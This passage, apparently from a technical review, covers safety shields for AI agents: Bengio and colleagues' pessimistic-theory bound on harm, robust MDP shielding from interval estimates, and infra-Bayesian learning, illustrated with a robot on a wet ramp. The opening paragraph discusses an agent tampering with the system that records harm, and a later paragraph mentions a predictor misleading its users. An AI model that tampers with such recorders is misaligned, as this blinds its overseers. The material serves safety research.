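The rule can also guard against tampering. Bengio and colleagues consider two theories: one predicts whether harm occurs, and the other predicts whether the recording system registers it. While the recorder works, both fit the data equally well, so the data can't rule out one in favour of the other. If the first theory counts tampering with the recorder as harm, the shield can block the first attempt. After a successful attempt, the data would start to favour the second theory, which is the wrong one.

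### The exploding bandit

The paper tests the rule on a simulated slot machine, or bandit, with ten arms. Each arm has some of ten possible features, and a hidden list of ten zeros and ones determines which features pay. An arm's average reward is the number of its features that pay, and every pull adds random noise. If a reward exceeds a fixed limit, the bandit explodes and the episode ends, so the most profitable arms are also the most dangerous. An episode also ends after 25 pulls or if the guardrail rejects every arm.

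Bengio and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes with each of four guardrails at several risk thresholds. One guardrail used the rule for independent data, one used the plausible set, one used the posterior average, and a "cheating" one used the true hidden list.

The plausible set's results depended strongly on α. When α was close to 1, the set contained few theories, the guardrail rarely rejected an arm, and the agent often died. The extra risk increased the reward up to a point, but at a threshold of 0.1 early deaths began to reduce it. When α was close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost everything, and both deaths and rewards were low. The rule for independent data was about as cautious, although its assumptions do not hold here. For intermediate values of α, the plausible set did slightly better or slightly worse than the posterior average. Even the cheating guardrail had many deaths at a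 threshold of 0.1, since 25 pulls with a 10% risk each give a 93% chance of an explosion.

This result is disappointing for a more complicated rule, but the test favours averaging because the experimenters drew each hidden list from the agent's prior. Under those conditions, the posterior average is correct on average. There are 1,024 possible lists, so a 95% guarantee requires α to be below about 0.00005, and the theorem gives no guarantee once α is above about 0.001. The settings with a reasonable balance of deaths and rewards may well have had no guarantee.

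A second test measured how often the bound was at least as high as the true risk. For larger values of α, the bound held much more often than the theorem guarantees. But for arms with a true explosion risk of 0.5, the bound was usually too low when α was large, and the high overall rate came from the less dangerous arms.

### When the true theory is not on the list

Every hidden list in the experiment was among the agent's 1,024 theories, so the experiment could not test what happens when every theory is wrong. In that case, Bengio and colleagues note, independent data still drive the posterior towards the theories closest to the truth in KL divergence. On the wet ramp, the closest theory is Model A, which understates the risk, so the bound on harm does not apply.

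Suppose the engineer gives Models A and B equal priors and sets the cutoff just below 0.01. If one of the models were true, this would give her a 98% guarantee. Model A's lead over Model B in log score grows by about 0.070 per trip, and Model B's posterior drops below 1% when that lead reaches ln 99, or about 4.6. This takes about 66 trips in expectation. Model A is then the "most pessimistic plausible model" because it is the only one left, and its risk estimate for the wet ramp is 0.01, while the true risk is 0.5. The chance that all 66 trips are dry is about one half, so the shield often discards Model B, the only model with a higher risk estimate for the wet ramp, before the robot has met a wet ramp.

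The proof fails at the cancellation step. If Model B were true, the expected odds in favour of Model A would stay the same from one trip to the next. Under the real process they grow by about 19% per trip, entirely because Model B is wrong about delays. A lower cutoff only postpones the problem, since dividing α by a thousand adds fewer than 100 trips. Only accidents can return Model B to the set. One fall is enough just after it drops out, and after 200 trips it takes about three.

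When two models are equally wrong, the set of plausible models never stops changing. For the fair coin and its two biased models, Bengio and colleagues prove that over a single endless run of flips, each model's posterior comes arbitrarily close to both 0 and 1 infinitely often. A shield would therefore sometimes keep only the more optimistic model and sometimes only the more pessimistic one.

Scoring the models only on falls makes the theorem hold on the original ramp, because Model B is the true model of a record that contains only falls. In the harder variant, Model B stays in the set, but its bound of 0.5 is below the true risk of 0.7.

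### Upper coverage

The bound holds if some retained model gives the unsafe event at least its true probability in the situation at hand. We call this condition upper coverage. The highest risk in the set then cannot be below the true risk, and the argument requires no posterior, prior or long record. The model that provides the coverage can exaggerate the danger and be wrong about everything else, including delays and battery life. A different model can provide the coverage in the next situation. On the original ramp, Models A and B together satisfy the condition as long as the shield keeps both. In the harder variant they do not, but adding a third model with a fall probability of 0.9 would fix that.

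Yang, Zheng and Li (2026) rely on a similar condition in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*. Their "uncertain model" gives a set of possible next states for each state and action, and they call it well-calibrated if the set always includes the real next state. If every state in the set is safe, so is the real one. As with upper coverage, the model can include any number of false possibilities as long as it doesn't omit a real danger. Their condition is stricter because it covers the whole next state for every state and action, whereas upper coverage concerns only the probability of the unsafe event in one situation.

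When risk is calculated over several steps, every model has to evaluate the same behaviour. Suppose a robot can leave a platform by the left or the right exit. One model predicts a hole on the left and another predicts a hole on the right. Each model has one safe exit, so the lowest achievable risk is zero under both, and taking the higher of the two values still gives zero. But neither exit is safe under both models. The shield should fix one backup policy, calculate its risk under every model, and then take the highest figure.

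An engineer can argue for upper coverage without knowing the true process if she knows which changes in conditions increase the risk. Less grip means more falls, so a model with less grip than any surface the robot will meet overstates the risk on all of them. She needs a lower limit on grip and some confidence that no other factor matters as much. The argument is weaker for people who step onto the ramp, because their behaviour has no obvious worst case other than always causing a collision.

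Another argument uses continuity. Suppose the robot slides 2 cm on a 10-degree slope, and each extra degree can add at most 1 cm. It then slides at most 5 cm on a 13-degree slope, so the engineer can call that slope safe if the edge is further away. Yang and colleagues base their method on a similar assumption. The method alternates between finding the largest zone that is safe under the current model and using data from inside that zone to rule out possibilities beyond it. On classic control tasks, the zone grew without any violations. Yang and colleagues also prove that data from inside a zone cannot enlarge it unless the designer assumes some such link between the inside and the outside. If the designer assumes that the world changes more gradually than it does, for example when a surface suddenly loses its grip in the rain, the method may rule out the real next state.

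### The cost of never dropping a model

The simplest way to preserve upper coverage is to keep every model forever. On the ramp, the shield then blocks only the 1% of trips that are wet, but blocking increases quickly with the number of models. If each of 20 models wrongly predicts danger in 5% of situations, independently of the others, the shield needlessly blocks 64% of situations. With 100 models, it blocks more than 99%.

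The exploding bandit is an extreme case. Under the most pessimistic of the 1,024 theories, every feature adds to the reward. A typical arm has five features, so its average reward under that theory is 5, while the explosion threshold is about 4. A guardrail that never dropped this theory would put the typical arm's risk at about 80% and reject nearly every arm, no matter how many earlier pulls had been harmless.

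Keeping every model also means that the shield doesn't relax when the risk falls. If the customer covers the ramp with grit and the true risk drops to 0.001, the shield still blocks every wet trip because of Model B. A reasonable compromise is to retire a model only on evidence from the situation in which it predicts danger. With a crash mat in place, the engineer could retire Model B after seven wet trips in a row without a fall, but not after any number of dry trips. If the real risk were 0.5 or more, the chance of seven wet trips without a fall would be below 1%.

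### Can anyone check the assumption?

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a 2026 forum post, accepts the proofs by Bengio and colleagues but argues that their main assumption, that the list contains the true theory, is as hard to establish as safety itself. Establishing it would require verifying that the system's picture of the world is adequate in every respect that bears on harm, and anyone who could do that would already have most of what the guarantee was meant to provide. The post adds that there is "no graceful degradation" if the assumption fails, and that the proofs cover only countable lists of theories. A list with every slip rate between 0 and 1 gives each exact rate a prior of zero, so the floor is also zero.

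The circularity is real for open-ended systems, but the claim about degradation is too strong. Suppose one theory on the list always assigns each observation at least 99.9% of its true probability. The same proof then shows that the lower bound on its posterior falls by about 0.1% per observation. With ten theories and δ = 0.05, the bound starts at 0.005, falls to about 0.0018 after 1,000 observations and reaches 0.0000002 after 10,000. A nearly correct theory therefore protects the shield for a limited time. Model B is too wrong about delays for this argument to provide any useful protection.

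Upper coverage also weakens the circularity, because showing that a model assumes less grip than the real ramp has is much easier than showing that the model is correct. The post's objection still holds for an AI system that gives advice on any subject, because nobody has an equivalent of grip for such a system.

LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded to develop safer AI, has kept the assumption in its newer work. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe a system that estimates the probability of statements in ordinary language and has no goals of its own. They require the set of candidate world models to contain a correct one, and defend this by arguing that the set includes computer programs of any length, which can express every known scientific model. This makes it more plausible that the set contains a correct model,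 but a shield also needs that model to have a large enough prior. Their priors shrink exponentially as programs get longer. If the correct program takes even 100 bits, its prior is around 10⁻³⁰, and the cutoff for a 95% guarantee would have to be lower still.

The newer system's guardrail relies on the predictor's own estimate of harm rather than on the most pessimistic plausible theory. It withholds an answer if that estimate shows that releasing it would raise the odds of harm too much. The ideal predictor is the posterior average, which on the ramp soon follows Model A. The paper acknowledges that its safety theorem measures harm by the posterior rather than by the true process, and that the theorem does not establish whether the posterior captures the relevant hazards. The designer must also check or assume that many individually acceptable answers do not add up to an unacceptable risk.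 The paper's main advance concerns a different danger, that training might produce a predictor that misleads its users in a coordinated way.

### Partial theories and mentors

The open problems that Bengio and colleagues list include finding bounds that need only partial explanations, like the cautionary stories people tell themselves before a risky decision. Burgess and Cohen take a first step in *Partial Bayesian Models for Guaranteed Safe AI*. Their models need not predict every observation. A weather model, for example, is active only when the next observation concerns the weather. If the set contains an accurate partial model, the combined predictions become accurate when that model is active, and a similar bound on harm holds at those times with probability 1 − δ. A partial model of falls on the wet ramp would not predict delays, so it could not lose weight for predicting them badly.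 It would still have to predict falls accurately, which is more than upper coverage requires.

The other way to limit excessive caution, which Bengio and colleagues suggest, is to hand control to a trustworthy mentor when the agent is unsure. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) develops this idea for an agent that plans with a mixture of all computable environments. The real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows for rewards as low as −L. After a long run of good rewards, the agent therefore sees little to gain and much to lose from trying anything new. Whenever the best value it can expect falls to −1 or below, a mentor chooses the next action. The agent also follows a mentor at random times, less and less often, to learn what the mentors can do.

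Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor at almost all times. They also prove that if L is large enough, the agent's own planning never triggers a given simple event before a mentor has done so. An event is simple if a short program can recognise it, and each extra bit in that program doubles the L required.

Only the performance result requires the assumption that the true environment is in the mixture. The safety proof depends on the mixture being broad enough to always include some environments where a new kind of event leads to disaster. If the true environment were missing, the agent might call its mentors far too often, which is a much better failure than sending a robot up a wet ramp. Even if the true environment is present, the agent may make many calls. The expected number of safety calls is at most L/(1 − γ) times ln(1/w), where γ is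 the agent's discount factor and w is the prior weight of the true environment. With L = 1,000, γ = 0.99 and w = 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the limit is about 7 million.

No computer can run this agent exactly, because it would have to consider every computable environment. An engineer with two models cannot rely on the agent's safety proof, because neither model allows for an unforeseen disaster. She could still use the same arrangement and have a remote driver take over whenever the ramp is wet. The driver would need to keep the robot from falling, or at least know when to leave it at the bottom.

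## Building the shield for a whole range of transition probabilities

In the harder variant of the wet ramp, the probability of a fall in both models on the engineer's list is below its true value of 0.7. If she has records of wet trips, she can replace the list with a range, say every probability from 0.3 to 0.8, and have the shield use the worst value in it. A robust Markov decision process, or robust MDP, does this for every transition. It has the same states and actions as an ordinary MDP, but each state-action pair has a set of distributions over the next state instead of just one.

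In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Edwin Hamel-De le Court and four colleagues build a shield for such a process, which they describe as a game between the agent and an imaginary adversary. The agent chooses an action, and the adversary then chooses any distribution from the set for that state and action. The adversary knows everything that has happened so far and can choose differently each time the agent returns to the same state. A policy is safe only if the probability of an unsafe event stays within the limit against every adversary.

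*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* builds shields from data the agent collects as it explores. In a simple example from the paper, the data put an action's risk between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%. A robust shield uses the upper bound of 30% and blocks the action, while an optimistic shield uses the lower bound of 10% and allows it.

### The worst distribution at each step

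The backward calculation from the ledge example needs only one change. Write 𝒫(s, a) for the set of distributions that belongs to state s and action a. Then

V(s, h) = min over actions a of max over P in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ P(s′) · V(s′, h − 1).

Suppose the engineer has recorded 100 creeping steps on the ledge. The robot reached the dock 50 times, stayed on the ledge 48 times and slipped twice, which matches the original model exactly. The usual 95% intervals are about 0 to 0.07 for slipping, 0.38 to 0.58 for staying and 0.40 to 0.60 for reaching the dock. The adversary gives slipping its maximum probability, 0.07. It then gives staying as much as possible, because a robot on the ledge can still slip later. Reaching the dock must get at least 0.40, so staying gets 0.53 instead of its maximum of 0.58.

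The worst-case risk of two steps on the ledge is then 0.07 + 0.53 × 0.07, or about 0.11, compared with 0.03 under the point estimates. With a threshold of 0.05, the shield keeps the robot in the hall. With 10,000 recorded steps in the same proportions, the upper limit for a slip would be 0.023 and the two-step risk 0.034, so the shield would let the robot onto the ledge.

The robust shield's caution is useful when the record contains fewer slips than the real slip rate would predict. If the real rate is 0.06, about 6% of 100-step records contain two slips or fewer. A shield that treats the observed rate in such a record as the real one permits a step with a true risk of 0.089, which the robust shield blocks.

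The adversary chooses the transition probabilities separately for each state and action. This handles the platform with two exits, because the adversary can put a hole behind both, and the shield then permits neither. But the adversary can also combine errors that could never occur together, such as a floor that is slippery for creeping and grippy for dashing, which makes the shield more cautious than the data require. Sets that rule out such combinations would be more realistic, but computing the best policy for them is NP-hard in general, and in practice the computation quickly becomes too large.

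### Intervals from counts

Hamel-De le Court and his colleagues compute the intervals with Clopper and Pearson's 1934 method. The engineer chooses an error budget τ, the probability she accepts of the interval missing the true value. The upper limit is the highest transition probability at which a count as low as hers or lower would still occur with probability τ/2. The lower limit is the lowest transition probability at which a count as high as hers or higher would still occur with probability τ/2. For independent samples the method is exact at any sample size, which matters for rare events, where the bell-curve approximation is poor.

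A shield needs all its intervals to be right at the same time. If there are ψ intervals and each is wrong with probability at most τ, the probability that at least one is wrong is at most ψτ. A gridworld with 225 states and five actions has 225 × 225 × 5, or about 253,000, possible transitions, so an overall confidence of 95% requires a τ of about 0.0000002. Such a small τ widens the intervals only moderately, because their width depends on τ only through its logarithm. After 1,000 samples, the upper limit for a transition that has never occurred is 0.016, about twice what it would be with a τ of 0.001.

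Transitions that have never occurred are also a problem, because their upper limits stay above zero however many samples the engineer takes. Over an unlimited run, even a small chance at each step can make such a transition certain to happen eventually. The engineer therefore has to know which transitions are impossible, or assume that every possible transition has at least some minimum probability. Under that assumption, once the lower limits of the transitions she has seen add up to more than one minus the minimum, the remaining probability is too small for another transition, and the shield treats the rest as impossible.

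### A budget for the whole run

The robust shield also limits the total risk of a run, which a fixed threshold does not. It tracks a violation budget, which is the highest probability of an unsafe event that the shield will still allow. The budget starts at p, the limit for the whole run.

At each move, the agent chooses an action together with a new budget for each state that might come next. The shield imposes two conditions:

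- The average of the new budgets, under the worst distribution in the set, must not exceed the present budget.
- No state may receive a budget below the lowest worst-case risk achievable from it. An unsafe state therefore always needs a budget of 1.

In the chain of moves where a fixed threshold of 0.1 let the total risk reach 34%, an agent with a budget of 0.1 can take action B only once, because B has a 10% risk. The bad state uses up the whole budget (0.1 × 1), which leaves zero for the other state, so the agent has to take the safe action A from then on. If the data only narrow B's risk to between 0.08 and 0.12, the shield blocks the agent from choosing B with certainty, but lets it choose B with probability 5/6 and A otherwise, since 5/6 × 0.12 = 0.1.

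The soundness theorem states that every policy the shield allows keeps the probability of an unsafe event at or below p, against every adversary and over a run of any length. The proof resembles that of the lower bound on the true theory's posterior. The budget is a supermartingale that starts at p and equals 1 if an unsafe event occurs, so the probability of that event is at most p. This bound holds however the agent learns, and whether or not it has finished learning.

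A further theorem extends this to the real environment, provided that every true transition probability lies in its set. The intervals meet this condition with a confidence of, say, 95%. Before anyone collects data, a shield with a 1% limit and 95% confidence therefore guarantees only that the risk of an unsafe event is at most about 6%, most of which is the chance that the intervals are wrong.

The shield is also no stricter than the sets require, since under mild conditions it allows every policy that is safe against all adversaries, or one very close to it. The paper's bound on lost reward in the real environment is much weaker. One version contains a constant that can be as large as 2 × 10²¹ for a model with 20 states and a minimum transition probability of 0.1, so it is informative in the limit of infinite data but has very little use for a real robot.

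### Experiments with simulated samples

The researchers tested the shield in three simulated environments and a variant of each. In Media Streaming, an agent keeps a data buffer filled using fast or slow transfers and may use fast transfers at most 50 times in 100 steps. In the variant, each transfer randomly raises or lowers a danger level. In Color Bomb Gridworld, the agent crosses a 15 × 15 grid, where it slips 10% of the time, and must avoid bombs. The variant allows it to touch a bomb if it reaches a medic within ten steps and stays there for one more step. In Pacman, the agent collects coins and avoids a ghost. In the variant, the agent's moves go wrong 10% of the time.

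For every state and action, they drew between 10 and 20,000 samples from the simulator and built intervals with an overall confidence of 0.95. They then compared four shields. One used the true probabilities and another used point estimates. The other two were robust shields, one of which was given the set of possible transitions in advance, while the other was given only an assumed minimum probability.

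With small and moderate samples, the shield built from point estimates often missed the required safety level, although its agents frequently earned high rewards. Both robust shields met the requirement wherever they existed. Their agents earned less at first, but with more samples they earned nearly as much as agents whose shield was built from the true transition probabilities. In the slippery Pacman variant, small samples gave such wide intervals that no robust shield could meet the requirement, but an engineer would at least learn this before deploying the agent.

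The experiments show convincingly that point estimates are unsafe when data are scarce, but they are weaker evidence that the robust shields deliver high levels of safety. Four of the six environments required only a 50% chance of a safe run, and the other two required 95% and 99%. Each evaluation used 15 episodes, averaged over three random seeds, and an agent that is safe only 90% of the time gets through 15 episodes without a violation about once in five attempts. The case for the stricter levels therefore rests mainly on the theorem. The simulator also supplied independent samples from exactly the kind of process that the theorem assumes, so no experiment tested the shield on a process outside its sets.

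Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, built a robust shield from a fixed record of past behaviour, which is closer to the engineer's position. They assumed that the engineer knows which transitions are possible. They tested the shield on four benchmarks, repeating each experiment 1,000 times, and found that it helped most when the record was short. In a Pacman maze with 118,000 states, the worst 1% of shielded runs scored better than the average unshielded run at every record size. On a frozen lake with holes, short records led to policies that avoided the holes but never reached the goal.

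In some benchmarks, the shielded version of the original policy performed worse as the record grew. Galesloot and colleagues kept the threshold fixed, so narrower intervals let more of the risky actions pass under it. Part of the safety at small sample sizes came from the width of the intervals rather than from the threshold. Their shield also ignores past risk, so it doesn't bound the total risk of a run.

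### The price of an event nobody has seen

Suppose the engineer has made the robot creep along another ledge 1,000 times and it has never slipped, although she knows that it could. She gives this interval an error budget of 0.001. The upper limit u is the slip rate at which 1,000 clean steps would still occur with probability 0.0005, so

(1 − u)^1000 = 0.0005, which gives u ≈ 0.0076.

Even after 1,000 steps without an accident, the worst-case risk of an accident over 100 steps on the ledge is 1 − (1 − 0.0076)^100, or about 53%. Bringing that below 5% would take nearly 15,000 accident-free steps.

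The choice of interval has a large effect on the worst case. Galesloot and colleagues chose Hoeffding's inequality for its simplicity and note that tighter intervals may be possible. Its interval doesn't get narrower for rare events. With the same data and error budget, it adds a margin of about 0.06 to the estimated slip rate, which is eight times the Clopper–Pearson limit, and the worst case over 100 steps is more than 99%.

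If the 100 steps lead through 100 different states, each with 1,000 clean samples, the worst case is again 53%, but now it is far too pessimistic. She could combine those samples into 1,000 clean passages along the whole route, which would limit its total risk to 0.76%, as in a direct test of the agent. The worst case is higher because the adversary sets every transition's risk to its upper limit at once. If the risks were all that high, it would take an extraordinary coincidence for all 100 sets of samples to be clean.

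Collecting the samples also takes a lot of time and work. At 20,000 samples for each pair of state and action, the gridworld with 225 states needs 22.5 million. A real robot taking ten steps a second would need 26 days to collect them, and somebody would have to put it back into the right state before almost every step.

A robot whose position varies continuously may never visit the same state twice, so counting doesn't work. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* estimates the behaviour at one position from samples at nearby ones. The method assumes that disturbances stay within known bounds and that the dynamics are smooth, which would be false at the sharp edge of a patch of grease. It also needs a backup controller and a region that this controller never leaves.

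### A skid on a greasy ramp

All these intervals measure the uncertainty that comes from a limited number of samples. They don't account for the possibility that the state description leaves out something relevant.

Suppose the ramp is greasy on 10% of trips and the robot cannot detect grease. On a greasy ramp it skids with probability 0.9, and after a skid its brakes fail with probability 0.9, causing a fall. On a clean ramp it never skids on its own, but if someone started it in a skid, its brakes would fail with probability 0.01. The engineer's states record only whether the robot is skidding. She samples each state separately, as the researchers did in their simulator. She sends the robot up the ramp on 10,000 randomly chosen occasions, and on 10,000 others she starts it in a skid and lets it brake.

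| | Greasy ramp | Clean ramp | Typical 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a skid | 0.9 | 0 | 0.084 to 0.096 |
| Probability that the brakes fail after a skid | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.093 to 0.105 |

Neither interval contains a value that is right for any individual trip. The intervals give a worst-case fall risk of 0.096 × 0.105, or about 1%, so a shield with a budget of 0.05 lets the robot go. The true risk is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 8.1%, across all trips, and 81% on greasy ones, so it exceeds the budget even on average. Skids happen only on greasy ramps, where the brakes are bad, but her braking samples came mostly from clean ones.

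More data makes this worse. With only 20 samples of each kind, typically including two skids and two brake failures, both upper limits would be about 0.32. The worst-case risk would be about 10%, so the shield would block the trip. That decision would be correct only by luck, because the upper limit of 0.32 for brake failure is still far below the actual probability of 0.9 after a skid.

The theorem excludes this case by requiring that any two situations the designer treats as one state have the same sets of transition probabilities. The Pacman shield can ignore the coins because they don't affect how the ghost moves, but a shield for the ramp can't ignore grease, because grease changes the transition probabilities.

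Collecting whole trips would solve the problem here, because the brakes would fail in 90% of the records after a skid that arose by itself, and the computed risk would be about right. But those records describe skids under the policy that produced them. If a new policy also brakes sharply on clean ramps and causes skids there, the computed risk will be wrong again, this time too high. Another policy could make it too low.

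The engineer could also widen the braking interval by hand until it reaches 0.9, without ever thinking of grease. The worst-case risk would then be 0.096 × 0.9, or about 8.6%, which is above the true 8.1%. The proof requires only upper coverage at each step, meaning that the worst distribution in each set is at least as bad, for the budgets in use, as what really happens given the robot's history.

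### Drift, shared causes and rare transitions

The adversary may change its choice at every step, so the guarantee holds even if the environment changes, as long as the true probabilities stay within their sets. Suppose somebody polishes the ledge after the engineer has made her record, and the slip rate rises from 0.02 to 0.06. The interval from 100 steps still contains the new rate because it extends to 0.07, but the interval from 10,000 steps ends at 0.023 and no longer contains it. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* assumes a static environment, so this problem does not arise there.

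Samples that share a cause produce intervals that are too narrow from the start. Suppose the ledge is greasy all day on one day in ten, and the engineer records 1,000 steps in a single day. With probability 0.9, that day is free of grease. If she then records no slips, the formula gives an upper limit of 0.0076, whatever the slip rate is on greasy days. She would have to come back on 1,000 different days to learn as much about the days as the formula assumes she has learned about the steps.

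The assumed minimum probability can also be wrong. Suppose she assumes every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.01 and gives the interval an error budget of 0.001. After 757 steps that all end in the same state, the shield rules out every other outcome, and its upper limit for a fall drops from about 0.01 to zero. If a fall really has a probability of 0.001 per step, she has a 47% chance of seeing none in 757 steps. The shield then computes zero risk over 100 steps, while the true risk is 9.5%. A lower assumed minimum is safer but needs more data, about 7,600 steps with the same outcome for a minimum of 0.001, and she can't tell from the record which minimum is right.

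### Is a set easier to get right than a point?

An engineer who builds robust shields can fairly reply that any method can fail if its assumptions are wrong, and that a set is easier to get right than a point, because an interval can contain the true probability while a point estimate from counts is almost certain to be slightly off. She can also set the interval's upper end from knowledge independent of her samples, such as a lower limit on the grip of any floor the robot will use. A wide enough set also protects her from drift and hidden variables she has never thought of.

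The reply is right about errors that come from limited data, and the experiments support it. It is less convincing about errors in the state description. The greasy ramp's intervals surround an average over very different trips, and with more data they narrow around that average, just as a point estimate would converge to it. Galesloot and colleagues acknowledge that intervals that are too narrow can miss real risks, while intervals that are too wide make the shield overcautious. But their formula calculates the width from the number of samples and the chosen confidence, so it doesn't account for whether the robot can sense grease.

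The robot was protected in these examples because the range of probabilities did not narrow as data came in. An engineer who suspects hidden variables can fix the width of the range beforehand, for instance by keeping the upper limit for a slip at 0.07 however many steps she records without one. She then has to justify that figure by argument, since the data can't supply it, and it restricts the robot on every trip, because at 0.07 per step the shield would never allow it to use the ledge. A fixed margin is practical for the few transitions that lead directly to a fall, if she can identify them. If she applies it to every transition in the model, the shield soon blocks every action.

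## Relying on partial claims about the world instead of full models

An engineer who sets an upper limit on a slip makes a claim about one feature of the world and leaves the rest open. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning and decision-making that grew out of Vanessa Kosoy's research on AI alignment, gives every hypothesis this form. Such a hypothesis doesn't have to predict everything that happens, so it can be true even when every full model on the engineer's list is false.

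### Why a complete model is out of reach

The theory starts from an argument that realizability fails for almost any agent in the physical world. Appel and Kosoy (2025) point out in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that an exact Markov model of the world would need an astronomical number of states, and that simulating the world exactly would take far more computation than any agent inside it can perform. A larger computer doesn't help, because the agent is part of the world, so a complete model would have to contain the agent, including the model itself.

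Other learners cause a similar problem. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes two players who each assume that the other's strategy belongs to some class. A strategy that does well against the whole class may not belong to it, so at least one player may face an opponent she has ruled out. People who walk past a delivery robot every day also learn its habits and adapt to them.

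These arguments rule out an exact model, but an approximate one might be good enough. Suppose an agent assumes that a coin has a fixed, unknown bias and starts by treating every bias as equally likely. After h heads in n flips, it assigns a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2) to heads on the next flip, which is Laplace's rule of succession. If the coin instead alternates between heads and tails, the assumption is false, but the estimate approaches one half, which is a tolerable approximation.

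Now suppose the flips come in runs that double in length: one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. After 1,023 flips, the rule gives heads a probability of about one third, and the next 1,024 flips are all heads. The estimate reaches one half only after 341 of them. By the end of the run it is two thirds, and 2,048 tails follow. The errors last longer each time, and more data never corrects them.

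### Hypotheses that leave most of the world open

An infra-Bayesian hypothesis assigns each action a credal set, a closed, convex set of probability distributions over outcomes. Convex means that the set contains every mixture of any two of its distributions. The hypothesis is true if the real distribution is always in the set, whatever has happened before. The real distribution can vary within the set in any way, including in response to the agent's past actions. Appel and Kosoy give the example of a household robot that can describe objects with ordinary probabilities but needs a set of distributions for people.

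For the wet ramp, the engineer could claim that the probability of a fall on a wet trip is at most 0.8. This claim places no constraint on delays.

| Hypothesis | Original ramp (fall probability 0.5) | Harder variant (fall probability 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | false | false |
| Model B | false, because of delays | false |
| On wet trips, a fall has probability at most 0.6 | true | false |
| On wet trips, a fall has probability at most 0.8 | true | true |

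Several hypotheses can be true at once, and the weaker ones are harder to refute. In a robust MDP, the engineer supplies similar sets, whereas an infra-Bayesian learner has many candidate hypotheses and must find out which ones hold.

To choose an action, the agent calculates the worst expected reward that each hypothesis allows:

f(a) = min over distributions μ in M(a) of the expected reward under μ,

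where M(a) is the credal set for action a. If it knows which hypothesis is true, it takes the action with the highest f(a). Suppose the robot earns 1 for reaching the top of the ramp, 0.4 for taking a detour and 0 for a fall. Under the claim of at most 0.8, climbing guarantees only 0.2 on average, so the robot takes the detour.

### Regret against a guaranteed value

Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, studied how to learn the right hypothesis in bandit problems, where an agent repeatedly chooses among actions called arms. Appel and Kosoy extended the theory to a much wider class of problems. They measure the learner by its regret, which over T rounds is

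T × (the best worst-case reward under a true hypothesis) − (the learner's expected total reward).

On the ramp, the claim of at most 0.8 sets a benchmark of 0.4 per wet trip. If the stronger claim of at most 0.3 were also true, climbing would guarantee 0.7, and the learner would have to get close to 0.7 to keep its regret low. The benchmark is lower than the usual one, the best action in hindsight. Appel and Kosoy cite a result that, for some robust MDPs, regret against the best action in hindsight must grow exponentially with episode length.

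The method learns through an imaginary prediction market in which each hypothesis has a bettor and the odds serve as the learner's forecast. A bettor bets only when the odds are outside its hypothesis's credal set. The method sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. If the odds kept straying far from a true hypothesis, its bettor would eventually have more money than the whole market contains, which is impossible. With K hypotheses, the forecast's total error, measured by a squared distance from a true hypothesis's credal set, is at most ln(2K/δ) with probability 1 − δ. For 100 hypotheses and δ = 0.05, this limit is about 8.3, however long the method runs.

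This removes the problem that made Model B lose its posterior probability. The bettor for the "at most 0.8" claim never bets on delays, so it can't lose money on dry trips.

The main theorem bounds regret by

2T · D(ε) + α + 2Tδ.

Here D(ε), the decision-estimation coefficient, measures how much reward the learner may have to give up when hypotheses are too similar to tell apart. The tolerance ε shrinks as the forecasts' average error falls, and α limits how much the forecasts overstate the reward. An extra bettor that profits from overstated rewards keeps α small. If D(ε) shrinks at least as fast as some power of ε and the forecasts are good enough, average regret per round tends to zero. If D(ε) shrinks more slowly than every power of ε, no algorithm can keep total regret below T^c for any fixed c < 1.

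For robust MDPs with S states, A actions and T episodes of H steps, the theorem gives a regret bound of about H√(S³AT), ignoring constants and logarithms. This improves on an earlier bound that grew as T^(2/3), but in a gridworld with 225 states, five actions and 30-step episodes, the new bound still takes about 50 billion episodes to fall below the trivial limit of one unit of regret per episode. A learner may do far better than this in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

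### Experiments with a trapped arm

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a small infra-Bayesian agent and compared it with ordinary Bayesian agents. Both kinds of agent behaved identically when given the same single-valued hypotheses, as the theory predicts.

In one test with two arms, the first arm gave a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. These probabilities could change at every step, even in response to the agent. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second arm, which guarantees an expected reward of at least 0.4 per step. At worst it loses 0.3 per step compared with the better arm, while an agent committed to the first arm can lose 0.5. But the classical agents in this test were certain that the probabilities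 were at one extreme corner of the range. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a uniform prior would also have led a Bayesian agent to the second arm.

Another test used Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor fills a box according to how it expects the agent to choose. The agent found the best policy at every level of predictor accuracy, but it knew the payoffs and the accuracy from the start, so it had nothing to learn.

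The most relevant test for a shield is a bandit with a trap. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, the arm with the better odds also has a small chance of causing a catastrophe, with a reward of −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent plans for the worse case instead of assigning a probability to the world being risky. The table shows the agents that always took the action with the highest estimated value.

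| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4.0% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% risky | 4.0% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% risky | 65.0% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% risky | 1.5% | 0.4 |

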